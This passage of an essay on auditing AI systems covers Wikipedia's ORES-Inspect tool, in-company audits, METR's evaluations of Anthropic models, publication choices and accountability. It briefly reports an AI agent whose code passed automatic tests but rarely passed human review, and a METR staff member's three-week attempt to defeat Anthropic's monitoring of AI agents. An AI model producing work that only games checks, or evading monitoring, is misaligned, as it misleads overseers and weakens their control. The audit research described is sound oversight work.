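The people a system affects may notice faults that a general auditor has no reason to look for. *ORES-Inspect* (Levonian, Hagen and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool designed for Wikipedia editors to audit ORES, a model that scores how likely each edit is to be damaging. The scores influence which edits other people undo. A newcomer whose good edits keep being undone may suspect that ORES is unfair to newcomers, and someone who writes about LGBT history may notice mistakes on those pages. An auditor who measured only overall accuracy would miss both patterns.

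With ORES-Inspect, an editor can turn such a suspicion into a measurement:

1. Choose a group of edits, such as those by newcomers, from 35.6 million made in 2019.
2. Select cases where ORES and the community disagreed, such as edits that ORES scored as damaging but nobody undid within a year.
3. Read these edits and label each one as damaging or not.
4. Compare the error rate with that of another group, and discuss the result with the developers.

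Levonian and colleagues describe the design but report no user study, so there is no evidence yet that the tool helps editors find more faults. Because the scores influence which edits people undo, ORES can also lead the community into the same mistake, and the tool will then show no disagreement.

Wikipedia also makes its edits public, whereas rejected bank applicants have no shared record that an outside auditor could search. The auditor would have to find these applicants, interview them, and turn their complaints into test queries. A program could then send thousands of variations of those queries.

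### Causes, severity and the company's reply

Once an auditor has confirmed a fault, someone has to judge how serious it is. The Microsoft classifier also gave a negative label to a sentence about a man on parole. That matters little in a summary of hotel reviews, but someone could lose a job if an employer used the classifier to screen applications. The auditor can't tell from the API which of these uses is common.

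Finding the cause usually requires the company's staff. *Pragmatic auditing* (Benbouzid, Plociennik and colleagues, 2024) describes two trial audits inside organisations. In one, the auditors worked with the product owner, lead developer and lead interface designer of a system that gives engineers recommended settings for a safety component. They learned that the system did not record which recommendation the engineers chose, so nobody could check whether the engineers relied on the system too heavily. No query to the model would have revealed this. The paper lists who took part but not how long the work took.

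Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors mainly need access to people. In his view, an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none.

Figures for staff time are hard to find, even for well-documented evaluations. METR (2026) had API access to Claude Opus 5.5 for ten business days and used five tasks, under an unpaid agreement. The access period could mean ten days of work for one person or for a whole team. METR gives a clearer figure for another project, in which a staff member spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's internal monitoring of AI agents.

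METR wrote the first draft of its summary on Opus 5.5, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. A company that replies to an auditor's findings can catch mistakes, such as a test of the wrong interface. Letting the company edit the findings is riskier, because readers can't tell which sentences it changed. Printing its reply separately would avoid that problem. An auditor who has no agreement with the company keeps control of the text but may get no reply, as researchers found when they asked providers about suspected model changes.

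The auditor also has to decide what to publish. Other people need the exact prompts to reproduce a fault, but if the fault is dangerous, those prompts could also help someone exploit it. In its October assessment of Anthropic, METR included a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss after the company's redactions. An auditor who withholds prompts for safety reasons could include a similar table.

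### Which tasks need a person

Each row of this table covers one part of an audit.

| Runs unattended | Runs with periodic human checks | Needs a person each time |
|---|---|---|
| Sending stored questions and recording the settings | Comparing replies with stored answers that may go out of date | Choosing the question and the limit for a breach |
| Running fixed tests on code or sums | Scoring free text with a judge model | Deciding unclear cases |
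| Drawing random samples | Writing variations on existing seed instructions | Deciding which new behaviours to look for |
| Sending short queries to detect a model change | Setting a new baseline after an alarm | Finding out what the provider changed |
| Resending a suspicious conversation | Confirming and grouping an agent's reports | Judging how serious a fault is |
| Calculating rates and margins of error | Drafting the report | Considering the company's reply and deciding what to publish |

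A task in the left-hand column can run correctly and still give a misleading result. METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) describes an AI agent whose code often passed every automatic test but very rarely passed human review. The tests ran as intended but did not cover everything that makes code usable.

### Who answers for a wrong finding

An automated finding may depend on an auditor agent from one company and a judge model from another. The organisation that publishes the finding still chooses the question, the rubric and the threshold for a breach, so it should answer for any mistake. It can only do so properly if someone there has read the evidence behind each accusation, which is a good reason to spend the 104 hours in the example above.

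It is less clear how anyone would show that the auditor had been careless. Krywko reports that no standard exists for a rigorous audit of a leading AI model. Even a well-run test with a 5% false-alarm rate will sometimes flag an innocent company, and without a standard it is hard to tell whether the error came from chance or carelessness. The auditor can help by keeping the transcripts, model versions and settings, and by publishing corrections as prominently as the original finding.

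People also disagree about whom to trust with the job. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider existing evaluators too close to the leading AI companies. METR says it takes no funding from those companies, and others in the field reply that AI research has always been a small community. The arrangements Curi describes, including the government's testing framework, are voluntary. Henry Papadatos, director of the nonprofit SaferAI, told Curi that relying on companies' goodwill is not enough.

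A wrong all-clear is more likely to go uncorrected than a wrong accusation. The company will contest a wrong accusation, because it has the staff, the logs and a motive to do so. It has no reason to object to a wrong all-clear, and a user whom the model later harms may never have heard of the audit.

### Keeping pace with new models

Evaluators said in 2026 that they were struggling to keep up. Chiodo told Krywko that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, because it can't audit a role for which it has no expert. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

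Part of the difficulty is that models become too capable for existing tests. METR's original test measured how long a task AI can complete. According to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025), most of the test's tasks took people eight hours or less, and leading models could already do many of them, so METR was building longer ones. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that having two specialists attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and easily cost more than a million dollars, not counting the work of designing the tasks.

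Such a test may not last long. In METR's original data, the length of task that leading models could complete doubled every four months. At that rate, leading models would go from handling eight-hour tasks to handling 32-hour tasks in eight months. An audit of answers about voting takes much less work to update, since somebody only has to look up the new deadlines.

People still design new tests. METR had AI models propose evaluations, but its staff judged none of the proposals useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review.

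Findings can also become outdated before publication. METR (2026) recorded its observations on Claude Mythos 5.2 on September 23, using API access, a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher, and published them 47 days later, on November 9. By then it had released its broader assessment of Anthropic, which drew on far more internal information, and in the summary METR refers readers to that assessment for its wider view.
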